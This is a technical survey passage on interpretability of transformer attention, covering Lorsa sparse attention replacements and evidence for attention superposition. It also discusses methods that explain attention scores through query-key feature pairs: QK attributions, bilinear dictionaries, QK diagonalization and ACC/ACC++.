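All units in a group $g$ share the attention pattern $A^{(g)}$, which comes from an ordinary softmax over queries and keys. At each position $i$, only the $K$ units $u$ with the largest activations $z_{iu}$ contribute to the output. Training minimises the squared difference between this output and the original layer's output.

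Sharing keeps the parameter count manageable. A unit needs $2\,d_{model}$ parameters for its value and output vectors. If the queries and keys are $d_{head}$ wide and $d_{head}$ units share them, each unit's portion of the QK weights comes to another $2\,d_{model}$. The main models had the following sizes per layer:

| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
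| Separate attention patterns in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Width of queries and keys | 64 | 128 |
| Units active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters, original and Lorsa | 2.25M and 18M | 64M and 512M |

Lorsa has 500 to 1,000 times as many units as the original layer has heads, but only eight times as many attention patterns. A group of units with shared QK weights is almost the same as an ordinary head in which only some value dimensions are active at a time. Zhengfu He and colleagues still treat the units as separate because units in a group often have related but distinct functions, and sometimes their functions have no clear relation.

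They would have preferred simpler QK circuits, but the fit was much worse when queries and keys were narrower than in the original heads, or when there were fewer separate QK circuits than original heads. They suggest that a single operation may need a QK circuit with many dimensions, since induction has to match many different tokens.

Another experiment tested how much Lorsa gains from learning its own attention patterns. Lorsa left 11.3 per cent of the output variance unexplained when its QK weights were trained from random initialisation, 11.2 per cent when they were trained starting from the original heads' weights, and 12.4 per cent when the original weights were kept fixed. The researchers conclude that Lorsa learns information missing from the original QK weights.

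The small difference is also relevant to the single-head test. With fixed QK weights, every unit must use the attention pattern of one original head, yet the unexplained variance rose by only about a tenth. Without a limit on active units, 12 × 64 = 768 such units could reproduce a Pythia layer exactly, so the error comes from the sparsity limit and imperfect training. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because Jermyn and colleagues measured L0 at equal error. Lorsa units also can't add or subtract the patterns of several heads, which may be the main source of multitoken transcoders' gains. Still, the Lorsa result gives little evidence that a layer's operations need very different patterns from those of its heads.

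### What the Lorsa units do

Many units in Pythia are narrower versions of known attention heads. One performs induction only for "you". Others perform induction for last names, predict the next number in a sequence, suppress a repeated name or attend to the first token. The ICLR 2026 version of the paper also reports induction units that work on characters instead of whole tokens.

In Llama, a family of units retrieves the numbers in simple sums. For "36+62=", three units respond to the first number: one to numbers from 27 to 43, one to last digits from 4 to 6 and one to last digits from 6 to 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Another three units identify 62 in the same way. A different set of units attends to words on one topic, such as the presidency, from every later token in a sentence.

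To compare Lorsa with SAEs of the same size, the researchers asked GPT-4o to describe each unit or feature from examples and then predict its behaviour on other text. Across the layers of Pythia, Lorsa scored higher in 6 of 24 comparisons, lower in 3, and showed no significant difference in 15, so its units are about as interpretable as SAE features. Lorsa had a larger reconstruction error, as expected, because an SAE receives the output it has to reconstruct, while Lorsa has to compute it from the layer's input.

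Lorsa and the SAEs also share some faults. Most of the units and features were inactive, and the two methods tended to make errors on the same tokens and in similar directions. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

### Lorsa's three arguments for attention superposition

Zhengfu He and colleagues first argue that some heads do several jobs. For example, heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" also help with acronyms, copying and numerical comparison. Second, they argue that most heads have no clear pattern, citing the survey of GPT-2 Small, which they say failed to interpret more than 90 per cent of the model's heads. The survey classed most of those heads as having several jobs, so the first two arguments mostly concern polysemantic heads, which can exist without superposition.

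The third argument, that single operations are spread over several heads, addresses superposition more directly. As well as earlier SAE features and the 2024 toy model, the researchers cite their own units. They estimated how much of each Lorsa unit's output came from each original head in Pythia, then counted the fewest heads that together supplied more than 90 per cent:

| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa units |
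|---|---|
| One | about 1/2 |
| Two | about 1/4 |
| Three | about 1/8 |
| More than three | about 1/8 |

According to the paper's main text, about 25 per cent of units are spread over several heads, which matches the share that need three or more heads to account for 90 per cent of their output. If units that need two heads are also counted, the figure is about half. The 90 per cent criterion is strict, since a unit that gets 85 per cent of its output from one head and the rest from another counts as spread over two.

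The unit for "you" shows that a spread of this kind may prove little. Its output comes almost equally from two induction heads in the same layer. Lorsa's sparsity limit favours one shared unit over two when heads often act together, as an SAE's does, so the unit could be combining two heads that do similar work.

Initialization may also affect how units spread across the original heads. Wang and colleagues extended their remedy for dead features to Lorsa by dividing the new units equally among the original heads and initializing each one in the subspace its head uses. Units that start in one head's subspace and still end up spread over several heads would be better evidence of that spread than units initialized at random.

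### Replacing the rest of the model too

Lorsa can fill a gap in circuit tracing, a method for following a model's computation through interpretable features. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaces a model's feed-forward layers with a transcoder and graphs how the transcoder's features affect one another on a given prompt. Shi and colleagues point out that these graphs don't explain attention patterns, because the method keeps the original patterns fixed.

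Jermyn and colleagues added SAE features for attention outputs to such graphs. The new features showed the layer and position at which attention had acted, but they helped less than the researchers had hoped. They often resembled features already in the graph or were easy to guess from them.

OpenMOSS, the Fudan University research group behind Lorsa, has since combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a public tool that draws circuit graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lists about 16,000 Lorsa units per layer, with 64 active at a time. For each unit in a graph, the tool also shows which query and key features contributed most to that unit's attention.

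These contributions explain Lorsa's attention, which may differ from the original model's because a substitute can match a layer's output without working in the same way. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction (how closely a substitute matches a layer's output) from replacement (how closely the whole model's predictions match once the substitutes are in place). The error figures for Lorsa and multitoken transcoders measure only reconstruction. The paper's subtitle describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise". Some Lorsa units may likewise be parts of original heads, as expected for the half that come mostly from a single head.

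Zhengfu He and colleagues report replacing every layer of a toy transformer and finding clear circuits in it. In language models, they looked for Lorsa units that help form the queries or keys of units in later layers, as happens in induction, but their early attempts failed.

### Splitting the weights instead

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits the model's own weights into rank-one matrices, which avoids the problem of an overly flexible substitute. These parts must add up to the original weights, apart from a small remainder. Training also requires that the parts not needed for an input can be removed in any combination without changing the prediction much. These constraints leave less room for spurious parts, and making four times as many parts available did not increase the number used. Transcoder features, in contrast, kept splitting as the dictionaries grew.

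The researchers applied the method to a four-layer model with six heads per layer. Most of the query and key parts they examined had some weight in every head. Some were more concentrated. For example, one that makes verbs such as "is" attend to an earlier "it" or "there" was mainly in one head, with a smaller share in a second.

Operations can therefore span heads even when the parts come from the original weights. In the best-studied case, the heads that attend to recent tokens read from mostly different subspaces, and the paper suggests that together they can carry more information than one head could. If so, the operation seems to span heads because its content is too wide for one head, rather than because the model has too few heads.

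The same layer used only 15 query parts and 48 key parts, although its queries and keys have 768 dimensions in total. That suggests little crowding, but the method may have missed rarer operations. With only the parts the method identified as necessary, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12 per cent of its training.

### A control for flexibility

To interpret the single-head gap, researchers need to know how large it would be without superposition. They could train both kinds of multitoken transcoder on two sets of transformers whose operations they know. In one set, each layer would have at least as many heads as operations, but the heads would average, work together and do several jobs, as they do in language models. In the other set, each layer would have more operations than heads. If single-head features needed two to four times the L0 in both sets,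 the result from the 18-layer model would be little evidence of superposition.

The choice of encoder needs a similar check. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) replaces attention layers in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using a transcoder with a separate encoder for each head. Each feature can draw on only one head, so this design can't reveal operations spread across several heads. A joint encoder can capture such operations but may also merge heads that work independently. Training both designs on layers whose operations are already known would show how often each of these errors occurs.

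Testing for interference in a language model would then require the same test as in the toy models, where two operations that share heads are active together. A substitute layer makes this test possible because it represents the two operations as separate units. If the two operations are in superposition, the substitute should fit the original layer worse on texts that activate both, and the extra error should grow with the overlap between their head loadings.

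## Explaining attention scores by pairs of features

A substitute layer can reproduce an attention layer's output while attending for different reasons. To find out why a real head attended to a position, researchers split its attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. This split can show how much of the score comes from cross terms.

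### Features, bias and error

Kamath and colleagues call their version of this method QK attributions. They train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the residual stream at each layer. It describes the vector at position $i$ as a sum of features, a constant bias $\beta$ and an error $\epsilon_i$ that it fails to reconstruct:

$$x_i = \sum_a f_{ia}\, u_a + \beta + \epsilon_i.$$

Substituting this for both $x_i$ and $x_j$ in $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$ gives nine kinds of term, because each of the three parts of the query pairs with each of the three parts of the key. The terms add up exactly to the score, apart from the usual scaling. Kamath and colleagues list the terms by size, with a short description of each feature.

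Terms that multiply any part of the query by the key's bias add the same amount at every position, so they don't affect attention after the softmax, except through differences in normalisation between positions. The query's bias multiplied by a key feature makes the head favour positions with that feature, whatever the current token is. Terms that include an error have no interpretation, so the explanation is incomplete when they are large.

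Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use only the model's weights. They multiply each feature's direction by the next layer's query and key matrices, and find that features take part in attention most strongly in the middle layers. This method shows which pairs of features could interact, but not whether they ever occur in the same text.

### Why the model repeats "Sally"

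Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Earlier circuit graphs showed that the model copied the name from its first occurrence, but not why it attended to that occurrence. Kamath and colleagues found that the attention depends on two steps. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to the preceding "Aunt", mainly because features for first names in the query match features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." in the key. Those heads then copy the information that the previous token was "Aunt" to the "Sally" position. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend back to "Sally", partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle.

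The term that favours any name would be a cross term if we judged the head against an ideal induction head. But it helps here, because a name is likely to follow "Aunt".

To test the explanation, the researchers changed the strength of the "name of an aunt or uncle" features in the keys of about 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. Removing these features made the model predict generic names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". The researchers suspect they had to change so many heads because later heads compensate. When they froze the attention of the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

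### Two matches with weak cross terms

If the aunt is called "Aunt Mary Sue" and the text ends with "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". Two feature pairs contribute to the attention on "Sue":

| Feature in the query | Key: "token after 'Mary'" | Key: "name of an aunt or uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | strong | weak |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" | weak | strong |

The two strong terms add up in the score, so their effects on attention multiply. For example, if each adds 3 points, one match gives "Sue" 20 times as much attention as an otherwise similar position, and both together give it 400 times as much.

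All four features are active, so overlap between the two matches would show up in the cross terms. If the head had only one direction for both matches, each entry in the table would be a query number multiplied by a key number, and the product of the two cross terms would equal the product of the two matches. With two matches of 3 points, the cross terms could not both be small. They might be 3 points each, for instance. Weak cross terms therefore require at least two separate directions, or in Kamath and colleagues' terms, a matrix of attributions with rank at least 2.

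They chose this example because its interactions were interesting and easy to interpret, so it doesn't show that cross terms are usually weak. They call even this picture a "dramatic oversimplification" because several other kinds of pair also contribute. One is the query's bias paired with name features in the key, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names in general.

### Unrelated features can be a real match

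Features that seem unrelated can form a useful pair. When asked whether a banana is yellow, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two groups of heads to compare the colour with the fruit. In the first group, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, "yellow" in the query and "banana" in the key raise the score, while "red" and "banana" lower it. Discordance heads do the reverse. A large term for "red" and "banana" is how a discordance head detects a false statement, though it might look like interference.

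Steering experiments supported this account. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads, the concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended to it more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head could also change the answer. The same heads seem to check sums such as 18+5=23.

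A multiple-choice question gave a similar result. The heads that select an answer attend to "correct answer" features in the keys. Part of this attention comes from the query's bias, and it is stronger when the query indicates that the model has to choose an option. Weakening these features on the right option and adding them to a wrong one changed the model's choice.

Some pairs of features are hard to classify because they never occur together. In one of these heads, Luger and colleagues found that the query feature for multiple-choice questions never activates with the key feature that matters in sentiment classification. Any weight between the two could be a by-product of overlap or part of the head's more general function, and ordinary text can't show which.

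### What a list of terms leaves out

QK attributions explain a score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of other positions. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They can compute both positive and negative attributions at every position, but have no automatic way to find the negative ones that matter. Luger and colleagues also note that studying one pair of positions at a time would miss any rule that depends on the scores of other positions.

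A ranking by size can also hide many small terms that matter together. If 50 features are active at each position, they form 2,500 pairs. If each pair contributes about 0.02 with a random sign, together they typically shift the score by about 1 point, yet none would rank near the top. The steering experiments tested only large terms, so they don't show whether the rest are noise.

### Removing most pairs at once

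*Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) tests many pairs together in layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 Small. The researchers trained two dictionaries of 2,400 features on the residual stream, one to produce the queries of all twelve heads and the other their keys. The main loss compares the resulting attention weights with the original ones. Two further losses replace only the queries or only the keys. These prevent the dictionaries from rotating the queries and keys together, which would leave every score unchanged.

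The dictionaries did not have to reproduce the scores themselves, because much of the variation in scores has almost no effect on the attention weights. If the matching position scores 6, raising another position's score from −5 to −3 increases that position's weight only from about 0.00002 to 0.0001. A dictionary that had to reproduce every score would waste features on such changes.

The researchers then calculated a weight $M^{(h)}_{ab}$ for every pair of query feature $a$ and key feature $b$ in every head $h$, about 69 million weights per layer. They trained a mask $m^{(h)}_{ab}$ over them:

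$$s^{(h)}_{ij} \propto \sum_a \sum_b z^Q_{ia}\; m^{(h)}_{ab}\, M^{(h)}_{ab}\; z^K_{jb}.$$

Here $z^Q_{ia}$ and $z^K_{jb}$ are the feature strengths, and the formula omits a small bias term. Every mask entry starts at 1, and a penalty pushes it towards 0 unless the pair helps reproduce the original attention. The researchers did not simply keep the largest weights, because those could belong to features that are rarely strong or never occur together.

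Masking removed more than 99.9 per cent of the weights and left 25,000 to 51,000 per layer, but most of the removed weights belonged to dead features. In layer 2, for example, only 144 query features and 524 key features were still active after training. The researchers say masking removed 80 to 90 per cent of the weights between live features. Based on their counts of live features, the share would be somewhat higher, between 89 and 98 per cent, if all the surviving weights connect live features.

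The rebuilt attention weights recovered almost all of the performance that the model loses when one layer's attention weights are set to zero. This is a lenient standard, because zeroing the weights hurts performance fairly little. Individual attention patterns looked highly accurate, with or without the mask, but had small errors where attention was more spread out.

The softmax explains why errors would appear there. If a position has attention weight $A$ and its score changes by a small amount $\delta$ while the other scores stay fixed, its weight changes by about

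$$A(1-A)\,\delta.$$

This is 0.01δ when $A = 0.99$ but 0.25δ when $A = 0.5$, so small terms that hardly affect a sharp head can matter when attention is divided.

These results support the view that most feature pairs contribute noise that the softmax suppresses, but they probably overstate how harmless the removed pairs are. Surviving mask entries could move away from 1 and compensate for some of the removed pairs. The dictionaries had also already discarded features with little effect on attention, so the mask did not cover those features' cross terms. The researchers warn that their training was probably far from optimal and that many features remained opaque.

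Some of the surviving pairs were easy to recognise. In two heads that attend to names, the strongest pair included the same key feature for names, which a separate query feature for titles also matched. The query features affected the two heads by different amounts, so heads that seem redundant may specialise in different contexts. Another query feature was active on a large share of tokens and made several heads attend to the first token. Attention sinks may therefore depend partly on a query feature that switches heads off.

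### One key feature for each query feature

Jermyn and colleagues tried a stricter design, QK diagonalization, in which each query feature can interact with only one key feature:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_a z^Q_{ia}\, z^K_{ja}.$$

In the rank-one version, $z^Q_{ia}$ and $z^K_{ja}$ are single numbers computed from the head's query and key. The model has no cross terms between different features. Training compares the softmax of the model's scores with the head's original attention pattern and penalizes active features.

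A head's dot product is already a sum of $d_{head}$ products, one for each dimension, so describing it by pairs of features is simpler only if far fewer than $d_{head}$ features are active. At that level of sparsity, the researchers struggled to reduce the normalised squared error to about 0.25. In almost every version, roughly 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the fit, however many features were available. The remaining features were mostly dead when the model fitted a single head. When it fitted all heads in a layer, many of them stayed active but cancelled out, half raising the scores and half lowering them.

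Many of the induction features were easy to interpret and went beyond matching a particular token. Some matched surnames, syllables that start with C or K, or words for directions.

Adding features did not reduce the error at a given L0, so Jermyn and colleagues suspect that the problem is the design rather than the training. They have moved on to features with several dimensions on each side. Luger and colleagues likewise suspect that sums of rank-one heads can't approximate every real head well.

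A head may combine its features in too many ways to describe with one-to-one pairs. If three query features each interact with three key features, a sparse diagonal model may need up to nine features to represent these interactions separately. The bilinear dictionaries had 14 to 20 active features on each side, which could form 196 to 400 pairs, compared with the 64 dimensions of a GPT-2 Small head.

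Small cross terms could also contribute to the failure. The target is the head's actual attention, including any effects of interference, and a diagonal model can represent those effects only by adding features. Comparing the error on sharp and spread-out attention would help test this, because small terms should matter more when attention is spread out.

### The smallest set of causes

Franco and Crovella's method, attention-causal communication (ACC), looks for the smallest set of earlier components (token embeddings, attention heads and feed-forward blocks) and the smallest subspace that explain why a head attended from position $i$ to position $j$. If these components had not written to that subspace, the head would not have attended to $j$.

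The softmax makes this problem nonlinear, so ACC replaces the attention weight with what Franco and Crovella call relative attention, the score minus the average of the other scores:

$$c_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{l \ne j} s_{il},$$

where $n$ is the number of available positions. Relative attention is always positive if the attention weight exceeds $1/n$. ACC splits it into terms for the singular vectors of $W_{QK}$, which often align with features, and keeps the smallest set of terms that add up to the total. It then divides these terms among the earlier components in the same way.

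The resulting subspaces were consistently small, and intervening on the signals in them changed the model's performance. ACC also found signals that control attention sinks. These signals were in the tokens that received attention in GPT-2, and in the tokens that attended in Gemma-2 2B.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, argue that this linear substitute includes components that the attention does not need. Their revised method, ACC++, works with the softmax itself and treats each pair of component and singular direction as a separate candidate, instead of choosing components and the subspace separately. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 Small has 9,216 candidates, from 144 earlier components and 64 directions.

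To rank them, ACC++ multiplies all the scores by a factor $t$ that rises from 0 to 1, and adds up each candidate's effect along the way. If $c_{ml}$ is the contribution of candidate $m$ to the score of position $l$, its rank depends on

$$G_m = \int_0^1 A_{ij}(t)\,\Big[\, c_{mj} - \sum_l A_{il}(t)\, c_{ml} \Big]\, dt.$$

The bracket compares the candidate's contribution at the chosen position with its attention-weighted average over all positions. The integral is useful because at full sharpness a weight may be so close to 1 that small changes have almost no effect. ACC++ removes candidates in rank order, highest first, until the attention weight falls below a threshold, usually between $1.5/n$ and $2.5/n$.

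The table shows the average size of the resulting graphs when a model has to name the recipient of a gift.

| Model | Components, ACC | Components, ACC++ | Connections, ACC | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| GPT-2 Small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |

Franco, Rohr and colleagues summarise the reduction in components as 50 to 90 per cent, but their averages for individual models and tasks range from 38 to 93 per cent. Most of the remaining signals used only one singular direction, and the circuits agreed with those found by other methods about as well as before.

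### What counts as unnecessary

A small example shows why ACC++ can drop so many terms. Suppose a head attends to one of ten positions with a score of 8, while another position scores 4 and the remaining eight score 0. The score of 8 is the sum of one term of 3, one of 2 and thirty of 0.1, and each term affects only the chosen position.

| Criterion | Terms needed |
|---|---|
| Account for all the relative attention, as in ACC | 28 |
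| Bring the attention weight below $1/n$ | 13 |
| Bring the attention weight below $2.5/n$, as in ACC++ | 2 |

Part of the reduction comes from the softmax, because the chosen position loses most of its attention well before its score falls to the average, and the rest comes from the higher threshold. Franco, Rohr and colleagues note that lower thresholds produce larger graphs, so the choice of threshold may explain some of the reduction in real models too.

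The thirty small terms in the example are not needed to explain the attention, but together they add 3 points to the score, which multiplies the ratio of the chosen position's weight to any other position's by about 20. Their sizes alone do not show whether they are interference or many weak but useful matches.

A term can also be unnecessary on one prompt and important on another. Franco, Rohr and colleagues found that a name-copying head in GPT-2 Small responds to different signals depending on the order of the names. It responds to signs that a name is the second item in a pair when the recipient's name comes second, and to more general signs of parallel structure when the recipient's name comes first.

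### Unnecessary terms and interference

The methods leave out different things:

| Method | Parts of the score | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| QK attributions | Pairs of SAE features, with bias and error | Nothing, but researchers examine mainly the largest terms |
| Bilinear dictionaries | Pairs of learned query and key features | Pairs that are not needed to reproduce attention across many texts |
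| QK diagonalization | Fixed pairs of query and key features | Interactions outside the fixed pairs |
| ACC | Singular directions and earlier components | Terms not needed to account for relative attention |
| ACC++ | Combinations of component and direction | Terms not needed to bring attention below a threshold |

None of these criteria identifies interference, because a cross term can have a large effect on attention. In the pentagon example, a neighbouring feature at four times its normal strength takes most of the attention from the true match. QK attributions would rank this spurious term first. A trained mask would have to keep it to reproduce the head's attention, and ACC++ would correctly identify it as a cause.

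ACC and ACC++ also start from attention that has occurred, so they would miss interference that prevented a head from attending to a real match. One of their signals can mix several features, because they count everything a component writes along one singular direction as a single signal. The contrastive covariances of Lee and colleagues instead isolate one known feature at a time.

To identify harmful cross terms, researchers would have to measure how each pair affects the model's predictions, as they did for interference weights in the tiny language model. For example, they could train the bilinear mask to lower the model's prediction error rather than to reproduce its original attention. The removed pairs probably included harmful interference if the masked model then predicted new text better than both the original model and a control given the same extra training without a mask.
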